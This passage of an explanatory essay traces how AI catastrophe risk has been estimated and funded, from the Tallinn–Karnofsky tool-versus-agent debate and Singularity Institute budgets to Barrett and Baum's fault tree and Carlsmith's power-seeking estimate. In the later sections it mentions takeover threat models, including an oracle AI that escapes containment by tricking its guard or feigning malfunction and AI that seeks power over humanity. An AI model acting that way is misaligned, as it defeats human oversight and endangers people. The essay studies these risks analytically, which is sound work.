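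Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take their survey results "with a large grain of salt". Müller and Bostrom wrote that they conducted their survey to learn what experts thought, not to obtain well-founded predictions. They still considered the answers reason enough to research the risks, a modest conclusion that doesn't require the percentages to be accurate.

### Multiplying the steps

Tallinn used a different method on 24 June 2011, when he tried to state exactly what he and Karnofsky disagreed about. As he understood it, Karnofsky believed that, barring disruptive events such as a nuclear war, there was a probability of 99% or more that all of the following would be true:

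- the first AGI will be a tool like the Google Maps AGI;
- it will have no side effects, such as taking over additional computers or giving manipulative answers;
- nobody will use it to create another kind of AGI.

Tallinn himself put the probability of this combination at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. He reached the first figure simply because the combination contained "too many ANDs", and the second after considering further evidence. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position and that his own wording would sound more reasonable, but that it captured his major intuitions and might be close enough for now.

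The probability that several things are all true is a conjunctive estimate. For three claims A, B and C, the formula is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The product falls quickly even if each step seems likely. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give about 0.50, and three of 0.5 give 0.125. If the three steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 99.7% for the result to reach 99%, which would be extraordinary confidence about a technology that doesn't exist. The result falls below 10% if each is less than about 46%, so Tallinn's first estimate doesn't require him to find any single step very unlikely. His second estimate, below 1%, requires each to be less than about 22%.

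The second and third factors must be conditional because the steps affect one another. In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely futures, the first AGI is a tool in 60 and an agent in 40. If 48 of the tools and 2 of the agents have no side effects, the overall chance of no side effects is 50%. Multiplying 60% by 50% gives 30%, but the chance that the first AGI is a tool without side effects is 48%, because 80% of the tools have none and 60% times 80% is 48%.

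Multiplying the separate probabilities can also give a result that is too high. A tool that works safely and well might make its owner more confident about using it to build an agent, so the third step would be less likely once the first two were true. "Too many ANDs" is a good warning against overconfidence, but calculating a number requires the conditional probabilities.

The result also depends on how many steps the scenario is divided into. Suppose a step with a probability of 0.7 consists of two smaller steps. Their conditional probabilities should multiply to 0.7, so they might be about 0.84 each. Someone who estimates each separately may well assign 0.7 to both and get 0.49. A critic can make almost any scenario look unlikely by adding steps and forgetting to raise the probabilities.

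Karnofsky also used this kind of argument when he objected that the institute's scenario required many specific things to be true. Both men could be right, since two detailed scenarios can both be unlikely. Tallinn's figure of less than 10% for a safe tool is not an estimate of the danger, because the remaining probability of more than 90% includes futures in which the first AGI is a harmless agent as well as those in which it kills everyone.

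It also doesn't show that the institute's work was valuable, because Karnofsky expected narrow AI to make the work obsolete first. He also thought it quite possible that the whole discussion would look silly in 50 years for reasons nobody could foresee. Suppose there is a 60% chance that narrow AI makes the work obsolete before there is any AGI. If Tallinn is right to give the safe tool a 10% chance in the remaining cases, the total chance that the work becomes obsolete is 64%. If the tool's chance is 50%, the total is 80%. Under this assumption, the two men's large disagreement about the tool matters much less for the value of the research.

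### Karnofsky's distrust of explicit figures

Karnofsky was reluctant to make these calculations. On 21 June 2011 he told Tallinn that putting a number on a probability he had very little sense of sometimes made his message less clear. When he wrote that the institute was "almost guaranteeing" that its work would become obsolete, he meant a probability about as high as he was willing to give on such questions, and he wasn't sure what number that was. Tallinn later remarked that there is only one mathematically correct way of dealing with uncertainty and conjunctions. Tallinn was right about how to combine probabilities, but someone still has to estimate them first.

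Made-up numbers are most dangerous when the stakes are enormous. Yudkowsky had illustrated this with the story that gave Pascal's mugging its name. A stranger threatens to use magical powers to kill a vast number of people unless he is given five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a larger number of victims, so a person who decides simply by multiplying the probability by the number of deaths will eventually pay.

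A critic quoted on the blog Slate Star Codex applied the same reasoning to donations. Giving $1,000 to the institute might reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, or by only 10⁻⁶⁵. If 10⁵² future lives are at stake, the donation saves 10³⁵ lives in the first case and far less than one life in the second. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between two such tiny probabilities, so the calculation can support either conclusion.

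The number of lives is also uncertain. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014) records a January 2014 discussion between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. Karnofsky considered guesses about how many people will live in the future very speculative. He also thought it debatable whether allowing a life to exist should count as some fraction of saving one. Yudkowsky did not consider the two equal, but thought they differed by less than a factor of ten.

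Salamon's calculation is not a clear case of Pascal's mugging, because a 7% risk is not tiny and she counted only about as many lives as there were people on Earth. Her effect per dollar, about one in 875 million, is small because a dollar is a small part of any large project. But her estimate was still a guess, and Karnofsky objected to guessed probabilities.

In 2011 he argued on GiveWell's blog that donors should not take such estimates literally. They should start from a prior, meaning what they would expect before seeing the estimate, and move away from it only as far as the estimate is reliable. If both the prior and the error of the estimate follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is:

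(prior ÷ *s*² + estimate ÷ *e*²) ÷ (1 ÷ *s*² + 1 ÷ *e*²)

Here *s* is the typical spread of the prior and *e* is the typical error of the estimate. Suppose a donor believes that good charities save about one life per $1,000, with a spread of one. The adjustment then works like this:

| Estimated lives saved per $1,000 | Typical error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.09 |
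| 8,000 | 8,000 | 1.0001 |

The last row, which uses Salamon's eight lives per dollar, has the highest estimate but the lowest adjusted value, because the error grows with the estimate. The adjustment therefore protects a donor against the mugger, who can name a larger number of victims without making his claim more reliable. A charity would do better to reduce the error through research than to claim a larger benefit.

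However, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Under a bell curve with a mean of one and a spread of one, a charity that saves even 20 lives per $1,000 is practically impossible. Suppose the donor instead expects charities to commonly differ by a factor of ten, and thinks Salamon's figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Repeating the calculation with the logarithms of the numbers then gives an adjusted range with a median of about 6 lives per $1,000 and an average of about 50, which is higher because of the small chance of a very large benefit.

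The same estimate therefore makes the donation look either no better than one to an ordinary charity or about 50 times better, depending on a prior that nobody has measured. Karnofsky's method is better than taking eight lives per dollar at face value, because donors must say how much they trust the estimate, but they still have to guess. Karnofsky also gave explicit figures when he felt strongly enough, such as a 90% chance that a supposedly Friendly AGI would fail, and he had no calculation behind that number either.

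## Did lack of money hold back risk modelling?

The early estimates of AI risk cost very little. Salamon put her calculation on a slide, Kruel sent emails, and a few people at the Singularity Institute built The Uncertain Future mainly over one summer. More money might have led to better estimates, but only if somebody wanted to build a better model and couldn't afford to. The institute is a good place to look for such a case because its staff had already built one model and spoke openly about their finances.

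### The institute's budget

In February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that the institute spent about $500,000 a year. Over the previous year it had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, added by email that gross receipts were $631,794 in 2009 and would be higher for 2010. The main costs in Karnofsky's notes come to roughly these amounts per year:

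| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's salary | $80,000 |
| Vassar's salary | $60,000 |
| Willey's salary | $50,000 |
| Salamon's salary | $36,000 |
| Fellows programme, at $15,000 a month | $180,000 |
| Everything else | about $94,000 |

The last figure is what remains of the $500,000. The fellows programme brought people to the institute for a few months at a time, and the staff said donations had almost covered its cost.

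Risk modellers earned little. Steve Rayhawk, first author on the paper about The Uncertain Future, received room and board plus $1,500 a month. At Salamon's salary, four people working on a new model for three months would have cost $36,000, about 7% of the institute's yearly spending. So the institute could have afforded another project of that size, though perhaps not a large one with hired programmers and paid experts.

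In early 2011 neither Salamon nor Rayhawk seems to have been working on such a model. Salamon and her colleague Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications. Rayhawk had been surveying the AGI literature and was now preparing a demonstration for a conference.

The institute also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. The stolen money would have paid Salamon for more than three years. In the part of his 2012 critique reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, Karnofsky called the theft a major failure of hiring, internal controls, or both.

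Thiel's gift made up between 36% and 50% of the institute's income, so losing him would have forced severe cuts. Karnofsky wasn't sure Thiel shared the institute's main concern. He had seen no public statement by Thiel endorsing its specific arguments, and thought Thiel might be giving because of the Singularity Summit, or to encourage interest in ambitious technology. A reader with experience of Wikimedia, the charity behind Wikipedia, recommended seeking many small donations, partly because they make a charity less susceptible to large donors' influence.

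### Did the staff want more money?

Karnofsky asked in the February 2011 interview whether substantially more funding would lead to substantially more activity. The staff said they had no immediate plans for more activity. They liked to have a slight surplus in case they found a useful conference or somebody they wanted to hire. They were also considering better living and working facilities.

One project did need funding: Vassar wanted to set up a "Persistent Problems Group", in which recognised experts would make sense of research on popular but poorly understood subjects such as nutrition. The staff also expected to need more money later, because a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once they had the theoretical groundwork and the right team. They did not mention a risk model, either among their current projects or among the things they would do with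 more money.

Louie Helm, who became the institute's director of development in September 2011, later complained that GiveWell had interviewed the wrong person. Karnofsky had spoken mainly to Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme. Helm compared this to asking a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. He believed Karnofsky had picked Murray himself, and that nobody in charge had seen the notes before publication.

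Karnofsky replied that he had asked Vassar, then the institute's president, whom to meet, and that Vassar had sent him to Murray. A donor and another person connected with the institute had also been in the room. Murray then asked Karnofsky to show the notes to Willey and Vassar, and he included the corrections they both sent. Helm thanked him and said he had not known these details.

Helm's complaint therefore does little to discredit the notes. Murray may not have known every plan, but two of the institute's leaders had a chance to correct the statement about funding, and it stayed in. Karnofsky also offered to discuss funding again and publish new notes. But the notes describe only early 2011, and the institute's plans changed a good deal over the next year.

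### The price list

In May 2012 Muehlhauser began a series of posts to show donors what they could pay for. He collected them under the title *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* and promised a concrete proposal with cost estimates in each. The proposals included:

- a scholarly wiki on AI risk, with articles by selected authors at about the level of *Scientific American*;
- money for good research papers;
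- short introductions to crucial topics;
- a description of the open problems in Friendly AI;
- efforts to reach young people with talent in mathematics and computer science;
- strategic research on AI risk;
- steps towards a Friendly AI team.

By this time the institute had more ideas than money. The series was meant to tell donors what the institute could do with their money, but none of its titles mentions a model. The closest item is strategic research, which covers questions such as when AI might arrive, how it might go wrong and which precautions would help.

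One reader, replying to somebody who wanted large-scale government funding, doubted that the institute could use a large sum well and guessed that its management would struggle to handle more than about twice its current income. The reader also warned that government money brings demanding disclosure rules.

Muehlhauser gave more direct evidence of a shortage in his July 2012 reply to Karnofsky. He and three others, Shulman, Paul Christiano and Nick Beckstead, had outlined a paper arguing that AI would be dangerous even without a sudden intelligence explosion. The argument was roughly this:

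1. Machines will eventually perform most tasks, because people can copy and modify them easily.
2. These machines will not necessarily do what people want.
3. Research can make it more likely that they will.
4. People should start the research now, because it may take a long time and AI may come soon.

He wrote that they would love to write the paper but had lacked the resources. He said much the same about "computing overhang", the possibility that powerful hardware will be widely available before anyone has the software for an AGI. In that case, people could run billions of copies almost as soon as the first one worked.

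This unwritten paper is the best evidence that a shortage held back work on risk. A risk model needs a clear account of how one event leads to another, and the paper would have provided part of it. For instance, if the danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, a modeller can't treat the probability of an explosion as an upper limit on the risk. But "resources" can mean time as well as money, and Shulman and Muehlhauser, who already worked for the institute, could write only one thing at a time.

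### Could money buy the missing research?

The LessWrong post *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* describes a shortage of staff and expertise as well as money. It argues that many AI researchers would take safety seriously if they saw enough good papers about it in the right journals, but that neither the Singularity Institute nor anyone else could produce very many.

The post turns this into a small model. A is the probability that somebody will create an AI, R is the share of researchers whom 100 good papers would convince, and C is the cost of one paper. If every paper convinces the same number of people, and the risk falls in proportion to the share who are convinced, then

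reduction in risk per dollar = A × R ÷ (100 × C)

For example, suppose that A is 50%, R is 10% and a paper costs $50,000. Each dollar then reduces the risk by one in 100 million, almost nine times the effect that Salamon's calculation implied. The result depends on guesses, as hers did, but it is easier to criticise because the calculation shows how the money is supposed to help and at least one of its inputs, the cost of a paper, can be checked.

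The formula assumes that a donor can always buy another paper at the same price. If only a few people can write good papers on the subject, extra money will soon stop producing more of them. Donors had some reason to worry about this. A LessWrong commenter reported that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated that a two-year position cost about $200,000. The commenter guessed that the institute had to hire two or three people to get one as useful for work on threats to humanity as its researchers Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord, because some hires did nothing relevant. On those figures, a productive researcher cost $400,000 to $600,000 for two years.

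Data was another problem. In the LessWrong discussion *Why no love for this project?*, one participant thought that Norman Rasmussen's report on nuclear reactor safety owed its accuracy more to its use of fault trees than to his choice of statistical method. Fault trees are diagrams that show which combinations of smaller failures would cause an accident.

In an invented case, a reactor overheats only if a pump and its backup both fail. If records show that the pump fails on one day in 100 and the backup fails to start one time in 50, the chance that both fail on a given day is one in 5,000, if the failures are independent. An analyst could draw a similar fault tree for an AGI. More money could have paid for a better tree and for interviews with more experts, but not for failure rates, because there was no AGI to measure.

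Lack of money did not stop all modelling at the institute. According to the same LessWrong discussion, Salamon and others were developing a model of AI risk in MATLAB, a program for numerical calculation. Neither Salamon nor Rayhawk appears to have said publicly that they gave up on a model for lack of funds, so the claim that money was the obstacle has no direct support from the people who would have known. Their silence is only weak evidence against the claim, since people often abandon projects without explaining why.

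### Money or management?

In May 2012, soon after Karnofsky published his critique, Muehlhauser listed how the institute had improved. For example, its staff had combined its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly. He said the improvements "would not and could not have happened without more funding" than the institute had received in earlier years.

A reader objected that many of the reforms cost very little. The institute had previously paid for AGI research by Ben Goertzel and rented apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows, and the reader thought some of the reforms were cheaper than either. Others pointed out that much of the list could have come from a basic handbook for charities.

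Muehlhauser's own account partly supports them. He had no management experience when he became executive director. He wrote that he solved almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, consulting people who had dealt with the same problem, and doing what they said. When he phoned the institute's official advisers, most said nobody from the institute had asked for their advice before.

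Yudkowsky then joined the discussion and said he had not meant to blame the institute's difficulties on a lack of funding. He had known that he could not run the organisation himself, and the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded. He wrote that the institute survived until it found Muehlhauser only because it had enough money to take risks, such as continuing to pay Muehlhauser long before anyone knew he would become executive director.

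Money helped mainly by giving a badly run organisation time to find a better manager. Muehlhauser was right that even simple reforms need somebody to carry them out, and that person needs a salary. But an institute that didn't ask its own advisers for help could easily have wasted a larger budget. A reader who had watched three other charities go through the same change said it often takes years and that the people involved always feel stupid afterwards.

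### Karnofsky's case for withholding money

GiveWell did not recommend the institute, but the institute was not asking for a recommendation in February 2011. Karnofsky's only remaining question was what to tell existing donors.

In 2012 Karnofsky went further, arguing that donors who accepted his criticisms would probably help the institute's mission more by withholding their money than by giving it, because the institute would then have a stronger incentive to improve. He suggested they use a donor-advised fund to keep the money available for work on the same problem.

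Muehlhauser objected to this plan because a charity that administers such a fund usually follows the donor's wishes, but in the United States does not have to. He also thought reforming the institute would be easier than starting a new organisation, which would have to attract its own donors and learn the same lessons. He added that improving an organisation costs money and doesn't excite donors, and that if they all waited for the improvements before giving, nobody would pay for them.

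Karnofsky's advice has a real weakness, because he wanted the institute to produce clear arguments and impressive achievements before the money arrived, and that work needed resources. Muehlhauser wrote that setting out hundreds of arguments and replies precisely would take a lot of them. He expected Bostrom's book on superintelligence to take more than two years, although Bostrom wrote unusually fast. But any careful donor asks for the case to be made first, and the institute had been spending half a million dollars a year without meeting Karnofsky's standard.

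The institute could also have tried to earn money. In 2011 Karnofsky suggested that people with unusual insight into AI ought to be able to create useful products in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. Success would have brought in profits and shown outsiders that the staff were as capable as they claimed. The staff replied that publishing methods useful for building an AGI could be dangerous. In 2012 Muehlhauser added that such products would distract the institute from its main work. An organisation in desperate need of money would probably have been more willing to try this.

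Some of the institute's supporters thought GiveWell's method was the problem. Helm wrote that the method would prevent GiveWell from recognising an opportunity as good as the institute even if one existed. He said Shulman had shown that GiveWell would have opposed funding smallpox eradication 100 years ago. Shulman replied that he had not predicted what GiveWell would do. He had criticised the bell curves in Karnofsky's examples because they implied that any success on the scale of smallpox eradication was practically impossible. Karnofsky told Helm that he was asking for extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim, and that he had already told the institute what would persuade him.

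### From strategy to mathematics

At the beginning of 2013 Muehlhauser changed the institute's focus from strategic research to technical work on Friendly AI. If lack of money had been the main obstacle to studying risk, he might have mentioned it when he explained this decision to Karnofsky. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he gives other reasons:

- Somebody had to start making technical progress, and he thought nobody else would.
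- He expected to learn some things about strategy only by trying to design safe systems.
- Technical problems attracted more brilliant people, who could then be persuaded to think about strategy as well.
- Academics paid more attention to technical results.
- The Future of Humanity Institute and other groups had taken over the strategic research, the training in rationality and the work of building a community.

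Christiano, for instance, was developing a mathematical theory that came out of a November 2012 workshop and writing a journal article about it. Muehlhauser was starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book so that people who came for the mathematics would also think about the wider picture.

Money still played some part, because Yudkowsky's strategy included raising enough to pay the researchers. With ten times the budget, the institute might have done both mathematical and strategic research. But like every organisation, it had to choose what to do first, and it chose mathematics.

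The choice also fits Yudkowsky's view of who would use the research. He wanted to support people who would build safety in from the start, and had little hope of making a careless AGI project's system safe by handing the project a set of results 30 years later. A team already convinced of the danger gains little from a more exact estimate of it. Such an estimate would have been more useful to outsiders, such as donors and governments, who still had to decide whether to take the danger seriously.

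Two other participants questioned whether the new direction was worth funding, but neither asked for a model of the risk instead. Jacob Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, and was less convinced than Yudkowsky that developers had to build in safety from the beginning. Amodei suggested that an AI using an opaque component, such as an object-recognition system, might learn that component's limits for itself.

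### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky later became one of the field's most important funders. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explains that in 2012 he assumed any very important subject would have a community of real experts. Since hardly any AI researchers supported the institute, he inferred that they had strong arguments against it and weren't bothering to state them.

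The distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at what those arguments were. None of the institute's supporters he spoke to could explain well why an AGI should be an agent, and friends in technical jobs often found the idea of a tool intuitive.

Both his assumption and his guess began to look wrong after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed them. These colleagues did not necessarily have a specific reason to dismiss the danger.

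Karnofsky's views were still changing early the following year, when Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed which disasters deserved a funder's attention. About half of GiveWell Labs' brief investigations already concerned global catastrophic risks, which could do unprecedented damage worldwide. Karnofsky did not think it was important to separate these from existential risks, which would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. He considered existential risks very improbable in general, and thought any enormous disaster might end human progress for good.

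Yudkowsky replied that a disaster with a 90% chance of ending humanity's expansion was in practice very different from one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could estimate such numbers precisely enough. They largely agreed about climate change and bioterrorism, and Karnofsky expected to hear that AI was a special case. Better modelling might have helped here, because a funder dividing money between several dangers needs a way to compare them, but the model would have needed the probabilities that Karnofsky considered guesswork.

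GiveWell Labs also began a brief investigation of AI that January. By June 2014, Karnofsky's best guess was that people were neglecting the problem even though action might help. The response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later that year surprised him most. The book received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI systems the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky had found the book's message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful, and had expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. He did not find the published criticisms convincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools.

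Reports from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 confirmed his new view. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the problem than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. He also credited MIRI with improving its operations.

Karnofsky does not list a calculated probability of catastrophe among his reasons. He changed his mind mainly because he discovered that the experts had no hidden rebuttal. A forecast did matter later, because in 2015 he significantly revised his view of how soon very powerful AI might arrive, which made the subject more attractive to him as a funder. His case suggests that the field could attract money without a good risk model, and that clear writing did more to attract it. Bostrom's book is some evidence for Muehlhauser's complaint about resources, because Karnofsky might have changed his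 mind sooner if donors had paid somebody to state the institute's arguments that well in 2011.

### Funding since 2015

Elon Musk made the first very large gift in 2015, when he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an overview from August 2015, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were each spending about $1 million a year, so Musk's gift was about five times their combined annual spending. MIRI's budget was already about double what it had been in early 2011.

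After the gift, Karnofsky at first wondered whether the field still needed his organisation's money, since the developments that convinced him might also have convinced other donors. The Future of Life Institute had invited researchers to apply for grants, and Open Philanthropy decided to contribute after studying the process. It also hired Daniel Dewey, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, to survey the whole field.

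In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority that year for his organisation, a rich funder. He called it an outstanding opportunity because it was extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably open to progress. He described it as a larger "bet" than the organisation was making on its other subjects, though not necessarily in terms of funding. He first wanted the staff to understand the main questions quickly, so that they could give money sensibly later.

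By 2023, Open Philanthropy had directed a total of $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The figure comes from an overview published that year and cited by Müller and Spielkamp in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. The Singularity Institute would have needed more than 670 years to spend that much at its 2011 rate. AI companies and governments have also provided money. OpenAI has offered grants for safety research since 2023, and Britain's AI Security Institute launched an international funding project for alignment in 2025.

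These sums show that AI safety no longer depends on one or two donors, but they don't show how much has gone to risk modelling. Most alignment research is meant to make systems safer, not to calculate how dangerous they are. A funder could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on alignment research and still rely on the same kind of guesses that Salamon used.

Müller and Spielkamp, who write for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, think this way of thinking about AI already receives too much money. They object that surveys of AI experts collect personal judgements, which people then treat as measured frequencies. They also suspect that researchers focus too much on dangers that are easy to model, such as a misaligned AI killing everyone, which involves a short chain of events. In a longer chain, human rights violations might weaken democracy, making governments less able to cooperate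 and eventually unable to deal with a threat to human survival.

Müller and Spielkamp admit that further research is needed to show how common this bias is and what effect it has. Their criticism of guessed probabilities resembles Karnofsky's in 2011, and it applies whatever the budget. But the suspicion about long chains is also an argument for spending more on modelling, because someone would have to work out how the steps connect. Historians and political scientists could supply evidence on some of them, such as how often rights violations lead to democratic decline. There would still be no comparable record for the final step, in which a weakened government faces an AI more capable than any that exists.

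## How do later risk models treat the choice between tool and agent?

Researchers have since worked out some chains of this kind in detail. To estimate how much the danger would shrink if people built tools instead of agents, they can change the probability of the step that requires an agent and recalculate. The result can mislead, however, because any model that includes only the harm agents do makes tools look perfectly safe.

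### A fault tree for superintelligence

A fault tree is a diagram with an accident at the top, linked through gates to the smaller failures that could cause it. At an AND gate, all the failures below must occur, while at an OR gate one is enough. If two independent failures each have a 10% chance of occurring, the combined probability is 1% at an AND gate and 19% at an OR gate. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), Rasmussen's 1975 study of nuclear reactors was the first to use fault trees on a large scale.

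Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a disaster in which a superintelligent AI takes control from humanity. Six conditions must all hold:

1. An AI that repeatedly improves itself can become superintelligent.
2. People build an AI that can start this process.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
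5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from causing a catastrophe.

Being an agent is not a separate condition in the model. Barrett and Baum mention "Oracle AI" as one way to contain an AI. The oracle may still have dangerous goals, and it might escape by tricking its guard or pretending to malfunction. Such an oracle is close to the boxed agent that Karnofsky contrasted with his tool. A tool without goals would help with the third condition, because it can't act, and also with the fourth.

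As an example with invented figures, suppose the other four conditions together have a probability of 50%. For an ordinary agent, containment fails 80% of the time and efforts to make its goals safe fail 50% of the time, so the risk is 20%. If an oracle design cuts containment failures to 20%, the risk falls to 5%. If a tool design also cuts the chance of unsafe goals to 10%, the risk is 1%. In this example, the risk from a tool is therefore five times as high if it is really just an oracle, as one side of the old dispute claimed.

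Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many too uncertain to quantify without much more research. They labelled some gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knew whether an AI needs several safety measures at once or just one that works.

Even the containment branch is ambiguous. Their text first says that containment fails if limits on the AI's growth fail *or* if people can't contain the finished superintelligence, but then says that both must happen. If the two failures are independent and have probabilities of 50% and 20%, containment has a 60% chance of failing on the first reading and a 10% chance on the second. The second reading makes more sense, because an AI that never becomes superintelligent would not need containing.

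The tree also has no branch for an owner who uses an obedient tool to take over the world. Barrett and Baum included hostile people only as a possible reason for an AI's goals to become unsafe. The 1% in the example therefore leaves out the danger that most worried Karnofsky in 2011.

### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith treated agency as a separate step in his risk estimate and assigned it a probability. He considered AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives; and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power over people. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

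He then estimated the probability of six premises coming true by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
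| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. His original estimate had varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

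Carlsmith's definition of an agent differs from Karnofsky's. A system that can only answer questions may count as an agentic planner if it chooses its answers to promote an objective, but a language model does not count merely because it writes a business plan. His test is therefore much like asking whether a program scores routes or displays, and some systems that look like tools would be agents in his model.

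Carlsmith gave the incentive premise 80%, mainly because planning seems useful for much of what people want done, such as running experiments or selling products. Training a planner might also be the cheapest way to automate many tasks at once, and a system trained only to predict text might develop planning its makers did not intend. The other 20% was mostly for the possibility that planning turns out to be unnecessary. He thought that people who say a task requires some human ability have a poor record. For example, a self-driving car works with little understanding of its surroundings.

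Changing only this premise gives:

| Probability of strong incentives | Risk of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% |
| 80% (Carlsmith's estimate) | 5.1% |
| 100% | 6.4% |

The premise could make a large difference if people had good reason to prefer tools. Companies now sell agents widely, which is strong evidence of an incentive to build systems that plan, but Carlsmith had already rated the premise so likely that being certain of it raises the risk by only 1.3 percentage points. Being certain of the third premise, that safe agents are difficult to build, would raise the risk to 12.8%. So once people expect agents, most of the remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can make them safe.

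The 1.3% is probably too low even on Carlsmith's own assumptions, because the calculation treats a world without strong incentives as if it had no risk. Somebody might still build a dangerous agent there, perhaps out of scientific curiosity. In an appendix he gave a shorter argument that leaves incentives out:

65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%

The 35% is the probability that safe systems are much harder to build, whether or not the incentives are strong. He put that probability at 40% with strong incentives, which he considered 80% likely, so it must be 15% without them (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). If the other two figures stay the same, the risk is 2.6% when strong incentives have a 20% chance and 5.2% when they are certain. A world where people mostly prefer tools then has half the risk of one where strong incentives are certain, instead of a fifth.

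Carlsmith's calculation can show how much risk agents add, but neither version shows how dangerous powerful tools themselves would be. He deliberately left out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and those in which a system does harm without seeking power.

### Does multiplying the steps make the risk look too small?

A forecaster can make an event look unlikely just by dividing it into more steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, which is similar to Tallinn's "too many ANDs".

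Yudkowsky's example was Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination. In late March, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on an explanatory website, notes that this implies about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates, and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. People who have read about overconfidence may hesitate to go that high. But if they refuse to go above 50% for any stage, they can give a six-stage path to victory at most a 1.6% chance.

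Jeff Kaufman's post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky on what usually goes wrong when people estimate a probability by splitting an event into stages. Yudkowsky says the most important mistake is failing to imagine properly that the earlier stages have happened. Someone who doubts that Trump can win delegates should rate his later chances much higher once he has won them. Similarly, if AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people would have learned that their precautions were poor, so the chance of worse damage should be higher than it seems today.

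Small errors in each step compound. Raising all six of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 100%, would make the result 12.7%, and lowering them all by ten points would make it 1.6%. Few people can tell whether their confidence in one of these premises should be 40% or 50%, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction.

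Carlsmith knew of the problem. He also estimated the chance that things would go well, and again got about 95% for avoiding catastrophe, though he admitted he was by then used to his own figures. He also pointed out that judging the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to happen. The criticism is a good reason to check the conditional probabilities, but it doesn't show that the true risk is higher.

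Models with OR gates can have the opposite problem, as the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. Listing more ways to fail can make almost any design look hopeless. In Barrett and Baum's tree, each approach to making an AI's goals safe can fail in ten ways, any one of which is enough. If each has a 1% chance and they are independent, the approach fails about 10% of the time. An analyst who considers 1% overconfident and uses 5% instead gets about 40%.

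### Can uncertainty dissolve the risk?

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, argued that Carlsmith's method gives too much weight to averages. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a similar series. On average, they put the probability that there would be strong incentives to build AGI systems and use them for real tasks at 97.2%. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk that an AGI, once invented, would escape control and cause a catastrophe.

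Bates then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had developed to study why humans have seen no alien civilisations:

1. For each step, the computer picks one respondent's answer at random.
2. It multiplies these answers to get one possible value for the risk.
3. It repeats this 5,000 times and shows how the results are spread.

About half the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. A single very low answer makes the whole product small, however high the other answers are. Bates reported a risk of 1.6%, the geometric mean of the results, which gives much more weight to low values than an ordinary average does.

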